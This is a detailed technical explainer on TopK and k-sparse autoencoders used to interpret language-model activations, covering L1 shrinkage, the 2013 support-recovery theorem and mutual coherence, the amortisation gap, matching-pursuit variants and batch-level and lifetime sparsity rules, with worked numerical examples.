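At the larger scale, the units are split across 512 parts, which have to exchange their largest values to find the k largest overall. Gao and colleagues cap the number of candidates from each part to reduce this communication, so the selection is exact only if no part holds more of the k largest values than the cap allows.

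The sparsity also reduces computation. After the program picks k units out of millions, the decoder and all the gradient calculations can skip the others, so only the first pass through the encoder has to involve every unit. This reduces the total computation by an estimated factor of up to six.

### How an L1 penalty shrinks activations

One reason Gao and colleagues give for dropping the L1 penalty is that it makes the surviving activations too small. Suppose that four atoms are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. Suppose also that there are no biases and that an input built from these atoms has the pre-activations 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and −1.2. The squared error is then the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and the values in the code, so we can consider each unit separately.

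With k = 2, TopK keeps 3.0 and 2.6. Any other values for these two units would increase the error.

With an L1 penalty of weight 1 and non-negative activations, the best value for a unit with pre-activation a minimises

(a − z)² + z

The derivative is zero at z = a − 0.5, so the first two units take the values 2.5 and 2.1. For the third unit, 0.4 − 0.5 is negative, so the best permitted value is zero. The same is true for the fourth.

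| | Pre-activation | TopK, k = 2 | L1 penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Unit 2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Unit 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Sum of activations | | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Error plus sum | | 7.20 | 6.70 |

Both methods keep the same two units, but the penalty lowers each unit's value by 0.5. This raises the error by 0.5 in total but reduces the penalty by 1, so the total loss falls by 0.5. Lowering the values this way is called shrinkage, or feature suppression.

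A weaker penalty doesn't solve the problem. The penalty subtracts λ/2 from each unit, so λ/2 must be at least 0.4 to keep unit 3 inactive, and this also reduces units 1 and 2 by at least 0.4. With λ = 0.2, units 1 and 2 would shrink by only 0.1, but unit 3 would become active at 0.3. The designer cannot set the number of active units and the amount of shrinkage separately, because λ determines both.

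*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) puts both rules into one framework, in which the code stays as close as possible to the pre-activations subject to a penalty on activity. If the penalty is the L1 norm and activations cannot be negative, the solution subtracts a constant from each pre-activation and sets negative results to zero. If the penalty is zero for non-negative codes with at most k active entries and infinite for all others, the solution is TopK. This second penalty does not grow with the size of the allowed activations, so TopK does not shrink the values it keeps.

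A trained autoencoder computes its values with the encoder rather than solving this minimisation for each input. During training, the penalty's gradient still pushes every active unit downwards with the same force λ, regardless of the unit's value. Training adjusts the encoder until the growing reconstruction error balances this force.

### OpenAI's refinement test

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by checking whether different activations would reconstruct the input better. They ran the encoder on an input, held the decoder and the set of active units fixed, and used gradient descent to find the non-negative activations of those units that minimised the squared error. In the four-unit example, this refinement would raise the penalised code from 2.5 and 2.1 back to 3.0 and 2.6 but leave the TopK code unchanged.

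The refinement tended to raise activations on average in ReLU models but not in TopK models, where the changes were also smaller. This is the evidence for shrinkage in the ReLU models, because refinement should raise values that a penalty has made too small. The error fell noticeably in both kinds of model, but that alone does not indicate shrinkage. The refinement starts from the encoder's own values, so it can only reduce the error or leave it unchanged, even in a model without any bias.

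TopK models have room to improve because their atoms are not orthonormal. If two atoms of length one have an inner product of 0.5 and the input is their sum, the correct activations are both 1, but an encoder with tied weights computes 1.5 for each because the other atom adds 0.5. With an inner product of −0.5, it computes 0.5 for each. These errors can go in either direction, which fits the finding that refinement neither raised nor lowered TopK activations on average.

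Refinement closed only part of the error gap between ReLU and TopK models, so shrinkage of the final activation values accounts for only part of TopK's advantage. The rest must come from the atoms and the choice of active units, which the test held fixed. The test cannot show why these are better in the TopK models. The penalty may also have distorted the ReLU models' atoms during training, or choosing units by rank may work better for other reasons.

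*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test and found the same pattern. Refinement raised the L1 model's activations by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap, but left the TopK model's mean activation unchanged. The 91% figure does not contradict OpenAI's result, because it refers to a different gap. Gao and colleagues measured the difference between the two models. The 2026 paper reports that the TopK model also closed part of a gap, so the gap it measures cannot be that difference.

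Dropping the L1 penalty can also make the learned features depend on the random start of training. Language-model activations often vary most along one direction, the first principal component. A single atom along this direction can supply a component of length 3 with an activation of 3. Two atoms at 60 degrees on either side of it can supply the same component with activations of 3 each, for a sum of 6. An L1 penalty favours the single atom, but the TopK loss is the same for both solutions as long as both fit within k. In an experiment on how TopK models represent this direction, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss made the features from different random starts more similar. The penalty also pulls activations down again, so a designer has to compromise between accurate values and reproducible atoms.

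### What each paper claims for the rule

The two papers justify the same rule with different lists of advantages:

| Advantage | Makhzani and Frey | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exact control over the number of active units | Claimed, with a sparse code for every input | Claimed, with easier comparison between models |
| No sparsity penalty | Claimed: sparsity is the only regulariser | Claimed: no λ to tune |
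| Simple and fast computation | Claimed: only matrix multiplication and sorting | Not on their list of benefits |
| Better features for classification | Claimed and tested | Not on their list of benefits |
| No shrinkage | Absent | Claimed and tested |
| Lower error than a ReLU model at equal sparsity | Absent | Claimed and tested |
| Removal of small activations, which makes units easier to interpret | Absent | Claimed and tested |

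Keeping exactly k activations fixes the sparsity level by definition, so the claim of exact control needs no experiment. The claim about speed is plausible because the method avoids the matrix inversions and decompositions of older dictionary learning, but the tables in the 2013 paper list error rates and no running times.

This method has no penalty to tune, but researchers still have to choose k. Makhzani and Frey trained with several values for each dataset, and the results depended on the choice. Fixing k also gives every token the same number of active units, however simple or complicated the token is, which Gao and colleagues consider probably suboptimal.

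Shrinkage appears only in the 2024 argument. Gao and colleagues trace the observation of shrinkage to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 work on the lasso (regression with an L1 penalty), and credit Wright and Sharkey with pointing out its effect on sparse autoencoders in 2024. Makhzani and Frey mention L1 minimisation only as one of the slow ways to compute a sparse code, and the penalty they criticise is the one on average activation. Their paper therefore does not support the claim in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that they proposed the k-sparse autoencoder to reduce feature suppression.

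The TopK rule clearly comes from Makhzani and Frey's 2013 paper. Gao and colleagues cite that paper in their abstract, method description and review of earlier work, and they call their own model a k-sparse autoencoder. In their statement of contributions, they credit Gabriel Goh, a co-author, with suggesting TopK, but they do not explain how he arrived at the idea. They do not cite the winner-take-all paper. Crediting the 2013 paper has since become customary. For instance, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites Makhzani and Frey for TopK and describes it as currently the most popular way to make an autoencoder's codes sparse.

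### Variants that treat negative values or losing units differently

Even with k = 3, TopK discards the value −1.2 in the four-unit example. It keeps 3.0, 2.6 and 0.4, which leaves a squared error of 1.44. AbsTopK, which Zhu and colleagues propose, keeps the k values with the largest absolute size, along with their signs. It would keep 3.0, 2.6 and −1.2 and discard 0.4, leaving a squared error of 0.16.

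They mainly argue that a model needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions to represent a pair of opposite meanings if its activations cannot be negative, but only one if they can. They show a unit that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. They trained autoencoders on four language models, including GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-4B, and report lower reconstruction error than TopK at most sparsity levels.

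Nelson and colleagues could not reproduce Zhu and colleagues' gain in reconstruction on real activations. They trained AbsTopK and TopK with OpenAI's recipe, using 4,096 units and k = 40. On the language model Pythia-160M, the error was 0.177 for AbsTopK and 0.166 for TopK. On the image model DINOv2, it was 0.235 for AbsTopK and 0.217 for TopK. They suggest that differences in training may explain the disagreement. AbsTopK did produce more consistent dictionaries. When they trained each model twice on Pythia-160M and matched the atoms from the two runs, the average similarity was 0.873 for AbsTopK and 0.813 for TopK.

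AbsTopK also had the lower error on artificial data, 0.318 against 0.447. But Nelson and colleagues generated these data from codes with both positive and negative values, which favored a rule that keeps signs. The results on real activations are better evidence about language models, and they do not settle whether signed units are worth using.

An earlier variant, *KATE* (Chen and Zaki, 2017), also uses the values of the losing units. It is an autoencoder for text documents, which are represented as word counts. Its hidden units use the tanh function, so their values lie between −1 and 1. Half of the k winners are the largest positive values and half are the most negative ones. Before setting the losers to zero, KATE adds up the values of the positive losers, multiplies the sum by a constant α, and adds the result to each positive winner. It does the same with the negative losers and winners.

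In Chen and Zaki's example, k is 2 and the values are 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.6. The winners are 0.8 and −0.6, and they become

0.8 + 0.3α and −0.6 − 0.4α

With α = 6.26, the value used in their experiments, this gives about 2.68 and −3.10. The losers have no direct effect on the output, but their values are now part of the winners' values, so they receive a gradient through the winners, whereas in a k-sparse autoencoder they would receive none.

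On a standard collection of newsgroup messages with 20 topics, a classifier using 128 KATE features was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 48.6% for a k-sparse autoencoder that Chen and Zaki programmed themselves. With 512 features, the gap narrowed to 76.1% against 67.5%. They attribute much of the benefit to the amplification by α and state that KATE without it is a regular k-sparse autoencoder, but their measurements of how much the units' weight vectors overlap suggest otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with 20 units was 0.268 for the k-sparse autoencoder, 0.154 for KATE without amplification and 0.097 for the full version. Over half of the reduction therefore came from something other than amplification, such as the tanh function or the separate selection of positive and negative winners.

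*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the TopK rule but adds an L1 penalty on the activations of units that were not selected for an input, provided that those units are active elsewhere in the batch. The penalty does not apply to the units selected for that input, so it does not directly shrink the values used in the reconstruction.

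## When a single encoder pass can pick the right units

A k-sparse or TopK autoencoder ranks its units by pre-activation, which measures how well each atom matches the input on its own. The k best matches are not always the best set of k atoms, because overlapping atoms can match the same part of the input. For example, take three atoms of length one:

w₁ = (1, 0, 0)

w₂ = (0, 1, 0)

w₃ = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

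The input x = (5, 2, 0) equals 5w₁ + 2w₂. With tied weights and no biases, its pre-activations are 5, 2 and 3. The input does not contain w₃, but unit 3 outranks unit 2 because w₃ overlaps with w₁. With k = 2, the autoencoder keeps units 1 and 3 and reconstructs (6.8, 0, 2.4), with a squared error of 13, although units 1 and 2 could have reproduced the input exactly.

Sparse coding methods correct mistakes in choosing units by searching in several rounds. Makhzani and Frey argued that one round is enough if the atoms overlap little, and they gave a short proof.

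### Iterative thresholding with inversion

Their argument starts from a search method called iterative thresholding with inversion (ITI), which they credit to Maleki (2009), in *Coherence Analysis of Iterative Thresholding Algorithms*. It takes a finished dictionary W and a known k, starts with a code of zeros, and repeats two steps:

1. Support estimation: let Γ be the positions of the k largest entries of zⁿ + Wᵀ(x − Wzⁿ).
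2. Inversion: set z_Γ = (W_ΓᵀW_Γ)⁻¹W_Γᵀx, and set all other entries to zero.

The vector x − Wzⁿ is the residual, the part of the input that the current code does not reconstruct. Step 1 compares every atom with the residual and adds the result to the current code. Step 2 uses ordinary least squares to find the values for the chosen units that minimize the squared error.

In the example, the first support estimate contains units 1 and 3, the same wrong pair the autoencoder picks. The best values for this pair are 5 and 0, because w₃ has a component in the third direction and the input has none. This leaves a residual of (0, 2, 0). In the second round the three entries are 5, 2 and 0, so the method picks units 1 and 2, and inversion gives the exact code.

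The errors in the first estimate come from overlaps between atoms. For atoms of length one and an input x = Wz,

Wᵀx = z + Hz, where H = WᵀW − I

The off-diagonal entries of H are the inner products between different atoms. If all atoms are orthogonal, H is zero and the first estimate is correct. In an overcomplete dictionary some atoms must overlap, and Hz acts like noise added to the true code. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) explains informally why repetition helps. Thresholding sets most of the inactive entries to zero, which removes their interference from the next estimate, so the noise shrinks each round.

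In the preprint of his paper, Maleki analyses two simpler variants without the inversion step. One of them, iterative hard thresholding, keeps the k largest entries in each round and leaves their values unchanged. He proves that it finds the correct support if k < 1/(3.1μ), where μ is the largest overlap between any two atoms. Coefficients of very different sizes only increase the number of rounds, roughly logarithmically in their ratio.

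### How the 2013 algorithm shortens the search

Since ITI starts with a code of zeros, its first support estimate is the indices of the k largest entries of Wᵀx. A tied encoder computes the same products, plus a bias. Makhzani and Frey keep this first estimate and skip the later rounds. They expect it to be good enough because the autoencoder can adapt its dictionary to the data, whereas ITI's dictionary is fixed.

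They also replace the exact inversion. The matrix (W_ΓᵀW_Γ)⁻¹W_Γᵀ, the pseudo-inverse of W_Γ, is a matrix P_Γ that minimises

‖x − W_Γ P_Γ x‖²

Here P_Γ corresponds to the encoder weights of the selected units. Computing the pseudo-inverse for every input is expensive, so they take one gradient step on this error instead. The same step updates the dictionary. Conventional sparse coding holds all values of the code fixed while it updates the atoms, but the k-sparse autoencoder fixes only the support and changes the values and atoms together. Backpropagation through the decoder updates the dictionary, and backpropagation through the encoder approximates the inversion. (In the published derivation, the gradient for the decoder weights stands where the gradient for the code belongs. The training algorithm itself is unaffected.)

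The autoencoder only loosely approximates the inversion step. The pseudo-inverse depends on the whole support, so unit 1 would need different encoder weights when active with unit 3 than with unit 2. The autoencoder has only one set of encoder weights per unit, so the values are inaccurate when active atoms overlap, even if the support is right. OpenAI's refinement test, which solves again for the values of the active units, is closer to the original inversion step.

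### Mutual coherence and the recovery theorem

The mutual coherence of a dictionary with unit-length atoms is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms:

μ = max |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| over all i ≠ j

It is 0 for orthogonal atoms and 1 if two atoms are identical or exactly opposite. In the example above it is 0.6, the inner product of w₁ and w₃.

Theorem 3.1 of Makhzani and Frey concerns an input x = Wz in which z has k non-zero coefficients, sorted so that z₁ is the largest and z_k the smallest. If

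kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

then the k largest entries of Wᵀx are at the positions of the non-zero coefficients, so one encoder pass finds the correct support.

The proof compares the lowest possible pre-activation of a correct unit with the highest possible pre-activation of any other unit. Write y = Wᵀx. For a unit i in the support,

yᵢ = zᵢ + Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩zⱼ ≥ z_k − kμz₁

where the sum runs over the other active units. In the worst case each of them lowers yᵢ by μ times its coefficient, and there are fewer than k of them, with coefficients of at most z₁. A unit outside the support has no coefficient of its own, so its pre-activation consists only of interference:

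yᵢ = Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩zⱼ ≤ kμz₁

Under the theorem's condition, kμz₁ is at most z_k/2. Correct units then have pre-activations of at least z_k/2, and all other units have at most z_k/2. (The first sum has only k − 1 terms, which leaves enough slack to rule out a tie.)

The theorem assumes that the dictionary reproduces the input exactly and that all atoms have length one. The 2013 training algorithm does not enforce this length. The proof also requires positive coefficients, although the theorem does not state this. A unit with a large negative coefficient usually gets a negative pre-activation, which a rule that keeps the k largest signed values would discard. The theorem guarantees the correct support but not the correct values, since each yᵢ still contains interference from the other active units.

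### Testing the condition with real dictionary sizes

There is a limit to how small μ can be when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. For m atoms of length one in n dimensions, the Welch bound gives

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

The lower bound on μ follows from summing the squares of all m² inner products between atoms. This sum is at least m²/n for any choice of atoms. The products of atoms with themselves contribute m in total, and each of the other m(m − 1) products contributes at most μ².

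The theorem requires k ≤ 1/(2μ) when the coefficients are equal, which is the most favourable case. The table applies this condition to the network that worked best for Makhzani and Frey on digits and to an autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 Small. Both calculations assume that the atoms reach the Welch bound.

| | Digits, 2013 | GPT-2 Small, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions | 784 | 768 |
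| Units | 1,000 | 131,072 |
| Lowest possible μ | 0.0166 | 0.0360 |
| Largest k covered, equal coefficients | 30 | 13 |
| Largest k covered if z₁ = 3z_k | 10 | 4 |
| k in the experiment | 25 | 32 |

The digit network could barely meet the condition, and only if its atoms were spread almost perfectly and no coefficient were more than about 20% larger than the smallest. Pen strokes of very different strengths would violate it. No dictionary the size of the GPT-2 autoencoder's can satisfy the condition at k = 32. Maleki's guarantee for the iterative method doesn't cover this case either, since it allows at most k = 8 at the same coherence. Unequal coefficients lower the limit in the one-pass theorem but not in Maleki's guarantee.

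One pass may still pick the right units at k = 32, because the proof assumes that every overlap is as large as the worst one and that all of them act in the harmful direction. In practice, overlaps vary in size and sign and partly cancel. If the 1,000 atoms for digits were random directions in 784 dimensions, the largest overlap would be about 0.17, and the theorem would guarantee recovery only up to k = 2. But with 25 equal coefficients, the total interference on a unit would typically be about 0.18 times a coefficient, and one pass would on average pick fewer than one wrong unit per input. For 131,072 random atoms in 768 dimensions and k = 32, the same calculation gives about five wrong units out of 32. Trained atoms are not random, so these figures only illustrate how far typical behaviour can be from the guarantee.

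### Does successful training prove that the atoms are incoherent?

Makhzani and Frey use the theorem to argue that when a trained network's reconstruction error goes to zero, the encoder has found the support, so "the learnt dictionary must be sufficiently incoherent". This does not follow, because low coherence is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. With k = 1 and two atoms whose inner product is 0.9, an input of 2w₁ gives pre-activations of 2 and 1.8. The encoder picks the correct unit, although the theorem would require μ to be at most 0.5.

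A low reconstruction error also doesn't show that the encoder found the only possible support. Take the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707). The input (2, 1) equals twice the first atom plus the second, but it also equals the first atom plus about 1.414 times the third. Both codes use two atoms and reproduce the input, so the error can't distinguish between them. Measuring the coherence of the trained dictionaries would have tested the claim directly, but the 2013 paper reports no such measurement.

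The same three atoms are a counterexample to a result that the paper quotes. Makhzani and Frey cite Donoho and Elad (2003) as showing that the sparsest code is unique if k ≤ 1 + 1/μ. For these atoms μ is 0.707, so the limit would be 2.41 and two-atom codes would be unique, but in the example they are not. Maleki, who cites the same work, gives the condition for recovering the sparsest code as k ≤ ½(1 + 1/μ). This lowers the limit to 1.21, so the condition no longer covers two-atom codes. At the lowest possible coherence, the correction lowers the limit from 61 to 30 for the digit network and from 28 to 14 for the GPT-2 autoencoder. Theorem 3.1 is unaffected because its proof does not use the uniqueness result.

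### The amortisation gap

Theorem 3.1 applies to tied weights, but a TopK SAE has separate encoder weights, which can cancel some of the interference. In the opening example, encoder weights of (1, 0, −0.75) for unit 1 and (0, 0, 1.25) for unit 3 would cancel all of it, making each pre-activation equal the true coefficient for any input. This works because the example has only three atoms in three dimensions. An overcomplete dictionary has too many overlaps for one linear encoder to cancel.

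O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this limit formally in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. An encoder is amortised if training produces one function that maps every input to its code, without a new search each time. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code. The theorem covers a one-layer ReLU encoder and codes with up to K active units, where K is at least 2. If there are more units than dimensions, such an encoder cannot return the exact code for every input, even where an unrestricted search could.

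For non-negative codes, the proof takes three steps:

1. If only unit i is active, with value 1, its pre-activation must be 1.
2. If units i and j are both active with value 1, the pre-activation of unit i is 1 plus whatever unit j adds to it. The total must still be 1, so unit j must add nothing.
3. This holds for every pair, so the matrix that maps true codes to pre-activations must be the identity, whose rank is the number of units. But the codes pass through a space with fewer dimensions, which limits the rank to the number of dimensions.

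The result is a worst-case statement about exact recovery of all codes. O'Neill and colleagues note that it is compatible with older proofs that one-layer encoders recover most codes drawn from a suitable random distribution. They left TopK encoders to future work, but part of their argument still applies, because a TopK encoder is also linear for a fixed support and so cannot return exact values for all codes with k active units. It may still choose the right units, since selection depends only on the ranking of the pre-activations, so Theorem 3.1 and the amortisation gap can both hold.

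To measure the gap, they generated artificial data with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They compared a ReLU autoencoder, a version with a multilayer encoder (MLP), and sparse coding, which optimises the code for each input by gradient descent. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true and learned features after matching them one to one. When both the codes and the dictionary had to be learned, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other two on the codes. On the dictionary, sparse coding and the MLP both scored about 10% higher than the ReLU autoencoder.

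Another variant kept the autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search run on each input. It scored highest when given the true dictionary. With a dictionary learned using the simple encoder, it did about as well as the plain autoencoder. So a better search after training does not necessarily make up for a dictionary learned with a weak encoder.

The results were less favourable to iterative search on real activations. O'Neill and colleagues trained three models, each with 16,896 units, on layer 9 activations from GPT-2 Small for 406 million tokens. The iterative method took 100 gradient steps per batch. For 500 random features from each model, GPT-4o wrote an explanation from example texts, and a second copy used it to predict which other texts would activate the feature. The F1 score measures the accuracy of these predictions and has a maximum of 1.

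| Encoder | Normalised error | Average L0 | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer with ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | About 0.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring values below 10⁻⁵ | About 0.6 |

The MLP had a lower error with fewer active units, and its features were easier to explain. It still encodes in a single forward pass, so the experiment is better evidence for a stronger encoder than for repeated search. The iterative method's higher error is hard to judge because it used far fewer units and its implementation was not optimised for this scale. None of the three models used TopK.

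### Choosing one atom at a time

Matching pursuit is an older search method that chooses atoms in sequence. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built it into an autoencoder, MP-SAE, and cited Makhzani and Frey for the link between low coherence and one-pass recovery. Its encoder starts with the residual r = x − b_pre and repeats three steps:

1. Find the atom w with the largest inner product w·r.
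2. Add this inner product to the unit's value.
3. Subtract (w·r)w from the residual.

Each step lowers the squared error by (w·r)². In the opening example, with b_pre = 0, the method first picks unit 1 with a value of 5, leaving a residual of (0, 2, 0). The residual's dot product with w₃ is now zero, so the second step picks unit 2 and the reconstruction is exact. Unlike ITI, matching pursuit does not re-solve for the values of units it has already chosen.

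Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the digits better at every sparsity level they tested, although its tied weights gave it half as many parameters. When they fixed k at 10 and enlarged the dictionary, MP-SAE kept improving, while the one-pass autoencoders levelled off.

They also used the Babel function to measure how much the atoms overlap. For a number r, it gives the largest total overlap between one atom and any r others, whereas mutual coherence depends on a single pair. The atoms in MP-SAE's dictionary overlapped more than those in the one-pass designs' dictionaries, but the atoms it picked for the same input overlapped less. TopK's dictionary had the least overlap. This supports a weaker version of Makhzani and Frey's claim, that training with one-pass selection favours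 atoms with little overlap. It also suggests that such an autoencoder may fail to learn features that point in similar directions.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests this on artificial data whose true features are known. The 20 features form a two-level tree of 11 parents, three of which have three children each. Each child's direction is at right angles to its parent's, but siblings' directions may overlap. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders tended to merge a child's direction with its parent's. MP-SAE recovered both levels when siblings had low or moderate overlap, but it also degraded when the overlap was high. On activations from four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the one-pass designs at similar sparsity. The paper does not present MP-SAE as a generally superior architecture. Matching pursuit is greedy, so it takes the best atom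 at each step without checking whether another combination would be better overall. It may also be poorly suited to data without a hierarchical structure.

### The shapes that TopK can separate

The recovery theorem assumes that each input is a sum of k atoms. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when the data have a different structure, by looking at the region of input space where each unit is active. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, whatever the other units do. A TopK unit is active only where its pre-activation is among the k largest. If b_pre is the encoder's only bias, moving an input twice as far from b_pre in the same direction doubles every pre-activation and leaves the ranking unchanged. The regions are therefore unions of pyramids with their tips at b_pre, and TopK can separate concepts that differ in direction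 from b_pre but not concepts that differ only in distance from it.

TopK also assumes that every concept needs the same number of units. Hindupur and colleagues tested this with five artificial clusters, each standing for a concept, in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions but had similar total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, which can activate more units for some inputs than for others, reached 80% for nearly all clusters and settings. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, different parts of speech likewise needed different values of k. The clusters in these tests exclude one another, whereas many features of a real language model can be active together, so the effect may be larger or smaller there.

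### The case for a cheap encoder

A one-pass encoder with 131,072 units needs about 100 million multiplications for each GPT-2 Small token. A matching pursuit search for 32 units that compares the residual with every atom at each step needs about 3.2 billion. This increase applies to every training token and falls on the encoder, the one part of a TopK SAE's computation that cannot skip inactive units. Storing the inner products of all pairs of atoms can save time, but for 131,072 atoms that table has 17 billion entries, and every dictionary update changes it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the same tradeoff, in which a sparse autoencoder gains speed by restricting its encoder but may miss better codes.

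A fixed amount of compute can therefore go toward a more accurate search, or toward a larger dictionary or more training data. OpenAI scaled the single-pass encoder to 16 million units. MP-SAE's main tests used image models and much smaller dictionaries, so they don't show which option is better at that size.

Some researchers also defend simple encoders because a more powerful one might find features that the language model does not use. O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to simple encoders too strict, because a language model builds its activations through many layers of non-linear computation. Their F1 scores show that the MLP's features are easier to explain, but do not measure whether GPT-2 uses them.

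## Choosing winners across examples, image positions and whole batches

The k-sparse and TopK autoencoders compare the activations of different units on the same input and keep the largest. Changing which activations are compared produces a different model. In their second paper, Makhzani and Frey compared one unit's activations on different inputs, and one filter's activations at different positions in an image. BatchTopK compares the activations of all units on all inputs in a batch together.

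### Three rules on the same sixteen activations

Neural networks usually learn from a small batch of inputs at a time. The activations for one batch form a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. In the example below, each rule keeps four of the sixteen activations.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Kept per input (TopK) | Kept per unit (lifetime rate) | Kept over the batch (BatchTopK) |
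|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0.3 | 9 | 9, 8, 6 | 9, 8, 6 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 7 | none | 7 |
| C | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3 | none | none |
| D | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | none |

TopK with k = 1 keeps the largest activation in each row. Unit 1 wins all four rows, so units 2 to 4 add nothing to the reconstructions and get no gradient from this batch.

A lifetime rate of 25% keeps the largest activation in each column. Every unit is now active on one input, but units 1, 2 and 3 are all active on input A. Inputs B and C have no active units, so the decoder returns only its constant for them. Input D keeps only its smallest activation, 0.5, because that is unit 4's largest.

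BatchTopK keeps the four largest activations anywhere in the table: 9, 8, 7 and 6. Inputs C and D have no active units, and unit 4 is not active on any input.

Suppose that the inputs have four entries, the four atoms are orthonormal and there are no biases. The squared error is then the sum of the squares of the discarded activations. Over the whole batch, it is about 115 for TopK, 74 for the lifetime rule and 25 for BatchTopK. No other choice of four activations gives a lower error here, because BatchTopK discards the smallest ones in the table. If the atoms overlap, another choice might give a lower error, because a large activation may duplicate what other units already contribute.

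In effect, TopK sets a separate threshold for each input, the lifetime rule sets one for each unit, and BatchTopK sets one for the entire batch. Scaling therefore affects the rules differently. If input D were twenty times as large, all its activations would be too. TopK would still pick unit 1 for D, but under the lifetime rule D would win every column. If unit 4 always produced values twenty times as large, the lifetime rule would keep the same entry in unit 4's column, but TopK would pick unit 4 instead of unit 1 for inputs C and D.

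BatchTopK is sensitive to both kinds of scaling, so inputs with large activations get more units even if they are no more complicated than others. Scaling every input to length one, as Gao and colleagues do before encoding, removes this effect. In the example, the largest activations in rows A to D become 0.67, 0.95, 0.72 and 0.73, and all others are below 0.60. BatchTopK then gives each input one unit, as TopK does. With a budget of eight, A gets three units and B gets one, because the count now depends on how widely an input's activity is spread over the units, and almost all of B's activity is in unit 1.

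For a batch of n inputs and a lifetime rate r, the guarantees are as follows:

| | TopK | Lifetime rule | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competes | All units on one input | One unit's activations on all inputs | All activations in the batch |
| Fixed number | k per input | r × n per unit | n × k in total |
| What can end up with nothing | A unit | An input | A unit or an input |
| Scaling up one input can change the selection | No | Yes | Yes |
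| Scaling up one unit can change the selection | Yes | No | Yes |

If the units use a ReLU, the fixed numbers are upper limits. For example, a unit that is positive on only three inputs in a batch cannot be active on five.

### The fully connected winner-take-all autoencoder

FC-WTA, the fully connected design of Makhzani and Frey, uses the lifetime rule. The encoder is typically a stack of several ReLU layers, and the decoder is a single linear layer. Training on a batch takes four steps:

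1. Compute the activations of the last encoder layer for every input.
2. For each unit, keep the largest activations across the batch, up to the lifetime rate, and set the rest to zero.
3. Reconstruct every input from the activations that remain.
4. Propagate the error back through those activations only.

At a lifetime rate of 5% and a batch size of 100, each unit stays active on five inputs. The average number of active units per input is the lifetime rate multiplied by the number of units. One of the digit networks in the paper had 2,000 units and a rate of 5%, so an average of 100 units were active per image. The number for a particular image can be far from that average, because FC-WTA sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for a single input. The k-sparse autoencoder that worked best on digits used exactly 25 of its 1,000 units for each image.

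Makhzani and Frey treat the batch as a sample of the training data, so selecting winners within it amounts to estimating a suitable threshold for each unit. The estimate is noisy because batches vary. A pen stroke found in 5% of all digits will usually appear in between one and nine images of a random batch of 100, but a unit that detects this stroke stays active on five images regardless. If eight images contain the stroke, the unit misses three of them, and if only two do, the unit can be active on three images without it.

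The code for an input also depends on the other inputs in the batch. If inputs C and D from the example form a batch of two with a lifetime rate of 50%, C keeps units 1, 2 and 3, while in the batch of four it had no active units. This dependence would be awkward in a finished model, and Makhzani and Frey switch the selection off after training.

The lifetime rate shapes the atoms much as k does. Makhzani and Frey trained FC-WTA networks with 1,000 units on handwritten digits at several rates. The atoms were very local at a high rate, longer strokes at a lower rate, and too global to divide a digit into parts at the lowest.

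According to Makhzani and Frey, FC-WTA can target any lifetime rate, trains all atoms even at a rate of 1%, and is only marginally slower than a standard autoencoder. The selection rule does allow any rate, apart from rounding to a whole number of examples per batch (a batch of 100 cannot support a rate below 1%). They report no running times to support the speed claim.

"Winner-Take-All Autoencoders" also applies the rule to a restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic network whose hidden units are randomly on or off. For each hidden unit, the method keeps the largest probabilities of being on across the batch, sets the others to zero, and then draws the random states. The rate is milder here, about 30%, because the binary states already limit how much information the hidden layer can carry.

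### Why convolutional autoencoders copied pixels

Fully connected networks are impractical for large images, and they waste units. In an FC-WTA network that Makhzani and Frey trained on faces, different units learned the same mouths, noses and glasses at different positions. Cutting the images into patches only partly solves this, because small patches miss larger patterns and large patches still require a separate unit for each position within the patch.

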